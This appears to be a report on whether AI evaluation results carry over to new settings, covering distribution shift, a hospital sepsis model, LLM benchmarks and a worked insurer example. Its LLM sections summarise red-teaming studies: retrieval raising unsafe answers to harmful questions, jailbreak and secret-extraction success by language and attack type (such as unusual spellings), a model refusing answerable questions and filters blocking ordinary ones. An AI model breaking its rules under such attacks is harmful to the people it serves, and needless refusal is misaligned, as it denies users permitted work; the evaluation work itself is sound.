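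Rankings held up best when the mix of people had changed and the relation mostly hadn't. But knowing the cause of a loss isn't enough to predict what will happen to the ranking. Changes in the relation account for all of the loss in the taxi data and only 60% in the accident data, yet the ranking held up much better for taxis.

Liu and colleagues also examined 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points from one place to the other. In most pairs (80% in one passage of the paper, 87% in another), the main cause was a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. The researchers suspect that tables often leave out something that affects the outcome, whereas a photo usually contains everything needed to label it.

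These findings seem to conflict with TableShift, where accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81, and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes had no clear link to the loss of accuracy. This is probably partly because TableShift's correlation pools all 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others both before and after the shift, which produces a correlation even if the ranking of models within each task changes. Liu and colleagues compared models within a single shift, which is closer to a buyer's problem. The two studies may also classify the same shifts differently, since a change in base rates usually changes P(*Y*|*X*) as well.

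The clearest example of a missing variable comes from Puerto Rico. A model trained in California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 was right 81.7% of the time there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The model had no information about language, and many of its extra errors in Puerto Rico involved occupations where language matters. When the researchers added a language variable, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico but only to 81.8% in California, so a developer who tested only in California would have had almost no reason to include it.

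The remedy depends on what has changed. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* suggests reweighting the old data when familiar cases have only become more or less common, and labelling more cases when new kinds appear. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the developer needs new data or different variables. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers statistical tests to identify which part of the distribution has changed.

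Later work still needs outcomes from the new place. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 shifts between places and warned that data from the old place may reveal little about how features relate to outcomes in the new one. But a small labelled sample can help a lot. Liu and colleagues tried adding just 250 cases from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, and concluded from their wider study that even a small validation set from the new place "goes a long way".

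### A sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

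Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Some of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined, as well as from moving the model to a new hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the Michigan researchers used a definition they considered more meaningful to patients and hospitals. The same patient could therefore count as having sepsis under one definition but not the other. Anyone comparing two test reports should first check that both define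 the outcome the same way.

A later study applied the model to nine hospitals in one network, where AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A change in base rates alone wouldn't lower AUROC, because the measure compares one patient with sepsis and one without. But very sick patients without sepsis can look much like patients who have it, which makes them harder to tell apart.

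Some of Epic's other tools transferred much better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside average | Range across outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
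| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One study |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration tool was almost exactly right on average, but individual hospitals got quite different results. Excluding studies of only COVID patients, the tool's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. A hospital that relied on the average could therefore have found that the tool performed better or worse than expected.

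Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The table shows the results when each health system sets its alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

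| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who are not flagged | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC was at or close to Epic's new range of 0.83 to 0.86 in Michigan and Oregon, and above it in the other two systems. The alert level varied far more. Michigan needed a level of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's level of 37.

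The share of alerts that were correct also depended on how common sepsis was. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model had separated patients as well as it actually did there, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had sepsis.

Each of the four systems had fine-tuned the model before using it, so these results can't show how the original would do in a fifth hospital. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that were part of the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably limited because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

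Even within one hospital, the result can change depending on whether researchers evaluate the model by visit or by individual score. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 measures how well it ranks patients over a whole visit. When Wong and colleagues instead measured how well each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC fell to 0.75. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises earlier studies for not taking a comprehensive approach to validation. A nurse who has to respond to each alert needs the result for individual scores, while a hospital that puts patients on a watchlist may care more about the result for whole visits.

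The new version beat the old one in all four health systems and at every alert level. Another hospital could reasonably have expected the same ranking, but would still have needed its own patients' data to set the alert level and estimate how many alerts would be false.

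## Judging whether a result holds elsewhere: language-model applications

The hospitals in the previous section used one sepsis model for one job, whereas the same language model can answer patients' questions, draft a bank's emails and search case law. The users, the documents the model reads, the subject and the language also vary from company to company. If a score for the model alone applied to all these uses, companies could skip a lot of testing.

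A difference of several points between two reports may come entirely from how the tests were run, so a tester has to rule out that cause before attributing the difference to a new application. In 2024 the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes all ran Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Singapore got 89.9% and the US 96.4%. After sharing code, the institutes traced the gap to how the software extracted answers and how much it let the model write, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) also reports that scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 because of differences in the instructions and prompting method.

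### When people ask the questions

A benchmark gives the model the whole question, while people type whatever they think matters. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured the effect of this difference using 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from the MMLU benchmark. They randomly assigned 650 paid participants to either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Each participant answered some questions alone and others after chatting with the model, and earned a small bonus for every right answer.

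The models' scores poorly predicted how well people did with them. A model's accuracy differed from its users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average when it had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 points when it could answer in its own words. A tester who has to rely on a benchmark should therefore at least let the model answer in the form that users will see.

The gap between the two models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when each answered alone in free text. Its lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues found two reasons. People leave out information, which hurts a model that would have answered the full question correctly. They also catch some of a model's mistakes, and the weaker model makes more of them. A company that paid extra for GPT-4o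 because of its 25-point lead would have got the better model, but a much smaller improvement than it expected.

Predictions for single questions were even worse. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If the two had differed only by chance, the correlation would have been around 0.9.

Both models are old now, and these participants had a written exam question to copy from. A patient with a vague pain has no such text, so the gap could easily be larger for a hospital's chatbot. Simulated users may help estimate the gap, but they need checking too. Training a simulator on some of the real conversations raised its correlation with real users' accuracy by more than 20 points.

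### When the application reads documents

Companies often add document retrieval to make a chatbot more accurate, but it can also make the chatbot less safe, even when the documents themselves are safe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this at the financial data company Bloomberg. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and used another model to judge the answers. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with documents, with large increases in unsafe answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five models.

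| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | At least one document judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but only about 5% of the retrieved sets contained one. Most of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came from safe documents. Sometimes the model used harmless facts in harmful ways, and sometimes it added information that wasn't in the documents, despite instructions to use only them. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a harmful question asked on its own, but not when its task is to summarise sources.

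Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B looked equally safe when given no documents. With documents, Llama's overall rate of unsafe responses rose to 9.2% and Claude's to about 1%. As with the copies of ResNet-50, models that scored the same in one setting behaved differently in another.

Gemma 7B, an apparent exception, gave few unsafe answers, probably because it was bad at using documents in general. On harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer, it refused 22% of the time and got only 42.5% right, while every other model got more than 60% right.

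The order of the models held up better than the rates. The rank correlation, calculated from the two published rankings, is about 0.83, and the same three models came last in both. Llama 2 7B ranked first without retrieval but fourth with it, so An and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. The ranking is more useful for ruling out the least safe models than for choosing among the others.

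These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a hospital's few hundred leaflets are very different from Wikipedia, so the increase for a particular application could be smaller or larger.

### When the subject changes

Another Bloomberg team, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), tested safety filters in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*. They listed the risks that matter to investment firms, such as biased recommendations and leaks of confidential information, then ran four general-purpose filters on 10,400 messages from red-teaming exercises, of which 5,898 were unsafe. In a second round, they added the missing financial risks to the filters' instructions. They also tested the filters on 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should block.

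| Filter | Unsafe messages caught, original instructions | Unsafe messages caught, financial risks added | Ordinary questions blocked, financial risks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 32.8% |

Only ShieldGemma improved much with extra instructions, but it then blocked a third of ordinary questions, which would make it useless at work. All four filters were even worse at catching unsafe replies from the system.

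Some of this is unsurprising, because the filters weren't built to notice that a request for a share tip can be a legal problem. The category that Gehrmann and colleagues call headline risk is a fairer test, because it includes most of what the filters were built to detect. They compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect filter. The developers of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and AEGIS had reported scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76 on their own test sets. On headline risk in the financial data, the filters scored 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58. Llama Guard 3 had the best published score and did worst on the financial data, but the published scores don't rank the filters fairly because each developer used a different test set. Differing definitions of the category explain part of the drop, but Gehrmann and colleagues don't think they explain most of it.

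The filters did generally catch messages that closely matched their original categories, such as those about violent crime. A bank could expect that part of a filter's result to carry over, but it couldn't assume the same for financial advice. AILuminate accepts financial advice that carries a disclaimer, as it does medical advice, but a regulated firm may break the rules on suitable recommendations even with one.

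The unsafe messages came from people trying to cause trouble, so the results don't show how many unsafe messages would get through in ordinary use.

### When the language changes

In 2025, safety institutes and government offices from several countries used Moonshot to test two open models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that, on average, people judged 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's acceptable. Results in languages other than English tended to be slightly worse, but all were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

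These averages hide larger differences between risks. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in other languages. One scored about 8 points lower in English than in the best language, and the other about 14 points lower. A company therefore can't assume that its English result is the best case and estimate its results in other languages by subtracting a few points.

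A model can also fail equally often in two languages but on different prompts. The Cantonese reviewers found that a model was about as likely to pass in English and fail in Cantonese as the other way round. If a company fixed only the failures it found in English, it could leave most of the Cantonese failures in place.

Translation can change the test as well. The Cantonese reviewers judged answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer tested for misuse in that setting. The automated judge was less reliable in some languages, disagreeing with people on 19% of answers in Japanese but no more than 5% in English. Most of the results come from a single run with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

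Singapore's red-teaming challenge in January 2026 tested applications rather than models on their own. More than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from seven simulated applications, first built in English and then adapted to regional languages such as Khmer, Thai and Malay. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded (IMDA, 2026).

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
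|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in phrasing that the application may not recognise | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spellings or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to authority or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Wrapping the request in another task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that most types of attack worked better in regional languages. Three of the four types did, though one by only a single point, and the fourth, appeals to authority, worked less well. The clearest result is for unusual spellings, where the success rate more than doubled. Even that increase can't be attributed to language alone, because participants chose their own attacks, and someone who had solved a challenge in one language may have found it easier in the other.

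Weaknesses didn't reliably carry over from one language to another either. The Vietnamese team found a weakness that let them finish the easy challenges within half an hour, but they had much less success when they tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other regional languages, such as Malay. Testing in one Southeast Asian language is therefore a poor substitute for testing in another.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

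Sometimes a score doesn't carry over to another application because the test didn't measure the quality it claims to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence of that quality. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still fail with the awkward numbers in a company's accounts, so the score would be weak evidence of general mathematical ability.

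For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth of the benchmark papers didn't define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested, as is typical for "harmlessness". At least 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

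Just over half of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, but only 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison a buyer most needs. Because the review covers what researchers reported, a benchmark without such evidence may still be valid, but a buyer can't tell whether it is.

A narrow metric can miss a serious fault even on a realistic task. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) cites code-writing systems that score well on whether their programs work, yet introduce security weaknesses in nearly 40% of their solutions. The paper's examples were chosen to support its argument that high benchmark scores often don't lead to usefulness in practice, so they can't show how common the problem is.

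One check is whether tests with the same label agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems, and compared the model rankings from the other 48. For bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection, two benchmarks with the same label often gave nearly unrelated rankings, and some pairs gave opposite ones. A company that chose the "least biased" model on one benchmark might have chosen a different model on another.

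One question in BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

How a test is scored can matter more than what it tests. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, exact-match answers and answers scored by an LLM judge. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Two safety scores may therefore agree mainly because both tests use a judge. Weak agreement between tests isn't always a flaw, though. "Bias" covers many things, and a model can treat men and women alike in one task but not in another.

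### Abilities that carry over

The same study found much more consistent results for abilities. Models that ranked high on one test of knowledge, reasoning or comprehension usually ranked high on the others too. This held for both models released before October 2024 and later ones. A buyer can therefore use a reasoning benchmark as a rough guide to which model will know more, even though the buyer can learn little from it about reasoning in particular.

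As with images, models can keep their ranking even when their scores change a lot. *OWE-Bench* (2026), from the company Mercor, tests current models on 26 long engineering tasks, using some test cases they can see and others they can't. Every model scored lower on the hidden cases, by 18 points on average. The models' own predictions of their hidden scores were 21 points too high on average. Mercor calls the drop in scores the "deployment gap", but the hidden cases are still part of a benchmark, and the gap might be wider with real users.

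### Predicting success from a task's demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what each question requires to try to predict which ones a chatbot will get wrong. A hospital can't learn this about its own questions from a ranking. Nature published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

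The method has 18 scales. Eleven cover skills, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person to answer. Each scale runs from 0 (the question doesn't need the skill) to 5 and above, and a written rubric with examples defines each level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings correlated well with the ratings agreed on by a panel of five people (0.86 on average).

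Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. For each model and scale, they fitted a curve showing how success falls as the demand rises. In its basic form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *d* is the question's demand, *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *a* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. They count only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure in a logic question is less likely to come from missing chemistry.

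Unlike a score, a model's ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. For example, a hypothetical model with an ability of 4 and *k* = 1.5 would answer 82% of level 3 questions correctly and 18% of level 5 questions. If 90% of one hospital's questions were at level 3 and the rest at level 5, the model would score 75% there. At a second hospital with equal numbers of each, it would score 50%. The second hospital could predict that score by rating the level of each question, without knowing the right answers.

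To predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each language model, using the 18 ratings and how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text. AUROC here measures how well a method separates questions the tested model gets right from those it gets wrong. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

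| Questions to predict | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, question text | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point | 4 points |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points | 8 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 points | 12 points |

The demand ratings lost less accuracy than the text-based method on new questions. The small calibration error is especially useful to a company with a pass mark, because it suggests the predicted average for a large batch of questions will be close to the true average. Predictions for single questions are much less certain.

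The predictions were also less reliable for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the method would need harder questions and higher difficulty levels to predict their failures well.

The ratings also describe only the question, not the application around it. The same question could get the same prediction at two hospitals with different fasting rules, even if the chatbot has information about only one hospital's rules. The study covers only text questions supplied in full, so it leaves out the effects of users and retrieval described above. The scales do not cover safety or fairness, although Zhou and colleagues invite others to add them.

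### Failures that carry over

On this evidence, failures are harder to predict than abilities. Different ability tests mostly produce similar rankings, but safety tests with the same name often don't. The retrieval study is a partial exception because its safety ranking stayed mostly the same, but it changed only the documents and kept the same questions and judge.

Individual failures carry over to a new application more reliably than successes do. Many of the harmful questions that a model answered unsafely without documents also got unsafe answers when it had documents to read, and retrieval added new failures. If a vendor's report lists questions that the model answered badly, a hospital has good reason to expect its own chatbot to answer them badly too. The exception was attack prompts that software had tuned against the model without documents, which worked less well once the model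 had documents.

A test result showing no unsafe answers deserves less trust as a guide to other applications. An and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 16 categories of harm. It gave no unsafe answers in 9 of them when it answered without documents, but gave some in all 16 when it was given documents.

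## Reusing a test report for a new application

A company that buys an application may get a test report based on someone else's use of it. Suppose a hospital uses a language-model application to summarise medical reports for its doctors. A health insurer wants to use the same application to summarise the medical documents that customers send with their claims, and the vendor gives the insurer the hospital's test report. The insurer has to decide which results to keep, which to adjust and which to replace.

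The hospital, the insurer and their numbers are invented, but the application resembles Changi General Hospital's summariser of colonoscopy reports from the 2025 pilot. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) says that the testers used about 100 anonymised reports and warns that 100 can't capture how much they vary. That warning was about reports from one hospital, while the insurer's documents come from many.

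### Comparing the two applications

| | Hospital | Insurer | Old result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Named in the report | The same, for now | Keep while the version is identical |
| Instructions and components | Summarise for follow-up care; personal-data filter | Summarise for a claim; same filter | Replace for the whole application; keep part of the filter test |
| Inputs | Mostly its own typed reports | Many scans, plus invoices | Adjust for familiar document types, then check; replace for new ones |
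| Users | Doctors | Claims handlers | Replace anything that relied on doctors noticing errors |
| Cost of errors | Wrong follow-up care | Claim wrongly paid or refused | Replace the pass mark |
| Metric | Eight clinical facts | Some of those, plus dates and causes | Recalculate for shared facts; replace for the rest |
| Evaluator | LLM judge, calibrated on the hospital's reports | Same judge | Replace the calibration |

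The first thing to check is the model version, because a vendor can update a model without renaming its product. The European Union's rules for self-driving vehicles define an identification number for the software that matters to a vehicle's approval. A test report could similarly identify the system tested by giving the exact model version, its settings and a copy of the instructions.

The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. Changi General Hospital changed its prompt slightly for the pilot so that the application listed eight facts in a format that scripts could read, which made scoring easier. A buyer should ask which prompt the product uses.

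The insurer needs a new system prompt because it wants different facts. IMDA warns that changing a system prompt to fix one kind of failure can cause another, and advises rerunning the full test set. The hospital's accuracy figure therefore doesn't apply to the insurer's version, even if both use the same model.

The meaning of an error rate also depends on who uses the output. A doctor would probably notice if a summary turned a 6 mm growth into a 6 cm one, but a claims handler might not. If the hospital counted only the errors that remained after a doctor's review, its error rate is lower than the one the insurer should expect.

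The judge needs new human labels from the insurer's documents. IMDA notes that even a judge fine-tuned for one purpose may not generalise to others. Simple scripts are easier to reuse. A script that compares an extracted date with the correct date works on any document, as long as the insurer supplies the correct dates.

### What carries over from the filter test

The personal-data filter's test results are the best candidates for reuse, because the filter runs before the text reaches the model and new instructions to the model don't affect it. In the hospital's test, the filter caught all 200 national identity numbers and 291 of the 300 names that testers had planted in typed reports.

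The insurer can keep the result for identity numbers in typed reports if it runs the same version of the filter with the same settings. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The insurer needs new tests for policy and bank account numbers, which the hospital never tried. Scans also need their own test, because the software that converts them into text may read the letter S as a 5, and a filter that looks for a letter followed by seven digits would then miss the number.

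A filter that works well at the hospital could even cause a problem at the insurer. The hospital wanted every name removed, but the insurer needs the names to check that each medical report belongs to the person making the claim. It must check this before the filter deletes the names.

### Predicting the error rate, then checking it

The hospital found a serious error in 17 of 400 summaries, or 4.3%. The table breaks this down by document type and adds the results of a sample the insurer labels later. The table includes only errors in facts that both organisations need.

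| Document | Errors in the hospital's test | Share of the insurer's documents | Errors in the insurer's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, one visit | 7 of 280 (2.5%) | 25% | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Typed, several visits | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Scanned | 6 of 40 (15%) | 40% | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Invoices and claim forms | Not tested | 15% | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Before labelling anything, the insurer can reweight the hospital's error rates by its own mix of documents:

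0.25 × 2.5% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.40 × 15% = 7.6%.

This leaves out the invoices and claim forms. The overall error rate would be 7.6% if the application got all of them right and 22.6% if it got all of them wrong. The forecast also depends heavily on the hospital's 40 scans, which are compatible with a true error rate from about 7% to 29%. And it assumes that other hospitals' scans are no harder to read, which the insurer can't know without looking at some.

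The forecast is still useful for planning the sample. The insurer can label 200 documents, and it should take most of them from types that are common in its claims and have uncertain error rates. That means 90 scans, 50 invoices and forms, and 30 of each kind of typed report. At nine minutes per document, the labelling takes 30 hours.

The insurer then has to weight the results by its real mix:

0.25 × 3.3% + 0.20 × 6.7% + 0.40 × 20% + 0.15 × 20% = 13.2%,

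with a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Simply counting the 31 errors in 200 documents would give 15.5%, which is too high because the sample deliberately contains extra scans and invoices.

The insurer also needs its own pass mark. Suppose its staff make a serious error in 8% of the summaries they write themselves, and it requires the application to do at least as well. The application fails because even the low end of the estimated error rate is 8.8%, though the hospital's 4.3% would have passed easily.

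The hospital's rates may still be right. On the three document types it tested, the sample gives 10.2 percentage points of error against the forecast of 7.6, and chance could explain the gap. Most of the increase over the hospital's figure comes from the insurer having more scans and a document type the hospital didn't test.

### Stating where the evidence holds

The application did much better on typed medical reports, with an error rate of 4.8% when weighted by the insurer's mix. The insurer could use it for those alone and leave scans and invoices to its staff.

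Makers of self-driving vehicles set limits like this in an operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) says these can include weather, location, time of day and types of road or traffic. The manufacturer must declare them when it applies for approval. Under the regulation, risk within the domain is also judged against that of a human-driven vehicle in similar situations. Evidence from dry daytime roads is therefore of little use in judging a vehicle whose domain includes snow at night.

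The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

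For a text application, the documents take the place of the roads. The insurer's statement might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Typed medical reports in English, up to 20 pages | Staff read scans, invoices, claim forms and longer reports themselves |
| Task | List the agreed facts for a claim | The application gives no opinion on whether to pay |
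| Users | Trained claims handlers who can open the original report | Customers have no access |
| Version | The model, instructions and filter named in the test report | The insurer tests any change before using it |

Someone also has to enforce the limits. Software can easily check a file's type, length and language, but it can't reliably recognise an unusual disease. In the approval file for a vehicle, the EU asks manufacturers to explain how it copes with conditions beyond its domain, for example by stopping safely. Similarly, the insurer's application can send a document outside its limits to a person without showing a summary.

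Stress tests can help set the limits. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, by the testing firm Advai, describes making inputs harder until a system fails and using the failure points to define where it may operate. The insurer could print typed reports, scan them at lower and lower resolutions, and see where errors start to rise. It might then be able to accept good scans and exclude only poor ones. Advai cautions that such tests aren't exhaustive and need repeating as threats and technology change.

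Narrowing the domain also leaves fewer documents to test on. Only 60 of the 200 labelled documents were typed medical reports, so the 4.8% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and the true rate could still be above the 8% pass mark. If the true rate is close to 4.8%, the insurer needs roughly 110 more typed reports to show that the application passes. Reviewers should score the extra facts the insurer needs at the same time, since errors in those will raise the rate.

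### How a safety case exposes a borrowed result

A test report can list results from an earlier application alongside results from the new one without saying which are which. A safety case shows the difference because it links each claim about an application to evidence and explains why that evidence supports the claim. Sidley describes the safety case as the central element of the UN draft, which sets no numerical performance requirements.

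The insurer's top claim might be that the application is safe enough to summarise typed medical reports for claims handlers. Part of the case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| At most 8% of summaries contain a serious error | The insurer's labelled sample | The sample resembles future claims and is large enough |
| The filter removes identity numbers | The hospital's filter test | The filter is unchanged and the insurer's typed reports use the same number formats |
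| The filter removes policy numbers | None | |
| Claims handlers notice most remaining errors | Corrections by the hospital's doctors | Claims handlers notice what doctors notice |

The last column shows the assumptions behind the borrowed results. The assumption about identity numbers is plausible and easy to check. The one about claims handlers is hard to believe once written down, so the insurer should plant errors in some summaries and count how many its own staff find. The empty row is also useful because it shows a gap that the words "filter tested" alone would have hidden.

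A well-organised safety case can still be wrong, because its author chooses the claims and may leave out an awkward question, such as whether the application does worse on reports about older patients. Someone else should therefore look for what is missing. Under the UN draft, authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests when they doubt a manufacturer's evidence.

### When to test again

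IMDA gives three triggers for retesting an application after release. The first is a scheduled review, which usually needs only a small, targeted part of the original test. Reviews should be more frequent where information goes out of date quickly, as with clinical guidance, and the test questions may also need updating. The second trigger is user feedback about something the tests missed. If claims handlers report that summaries confuse the date of an injury with the date of treatment, the insurer should add such cases to its test set.

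The third is a significant change to the application, such as a new model, system prompt, feature or connection to another system. IMDA advises repeating the same benchmarks to see what the change did. If the insurer later decides to accept scans, it also needs new test cases, because the old ones cover only the old domain.

A small scheduled test reliably detects only large changes. Suppose the insurer labels 50 summaries every three months and investigates if it finds six or more serious errors. If the true error rate has risen from 5% to 20%, the insurer has about a 95% chance of noticing. If the rate has risen to 8%, the chance is about one in five.

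Between tests, the insurer can start by monitoring things that need no labels, such as how many documents of each type arrive, how long they are and which hospitals they come from. If reports covering several visits become much more common, it can reweight its error rates the same day. It can also count how often claims handlers correct a summary, although this leaves out errors they don't notice.

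Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, which describes tests for Singapore Airlines, suggests another check. The company picks real inputs that differ as much as possible from those it tested before release, writes correct answers for them and scores the application. This is a good way to find new problems, but unusual cases are a poor guide to the overall error rate, so the insurer also needs a random sample.

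The new UN rules also require continuous monitoring, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). For the insurer, a useful record would include the document, the summary, any corrections and the software version.

Monitoring finds some failures only after they have affected people. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU's approval process for self-driving vehicles leaves their risks unresolved and keeps adjusting the rules and the technology after release, with the public as subjects of the experiment. At the insurer, the subjects would be customers whose claims it wrongly refuses. The insurer could reduce that risk by having staff keep writing their own summaries for the first few weeks and compare them with the application's.

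### The cost of testing every application

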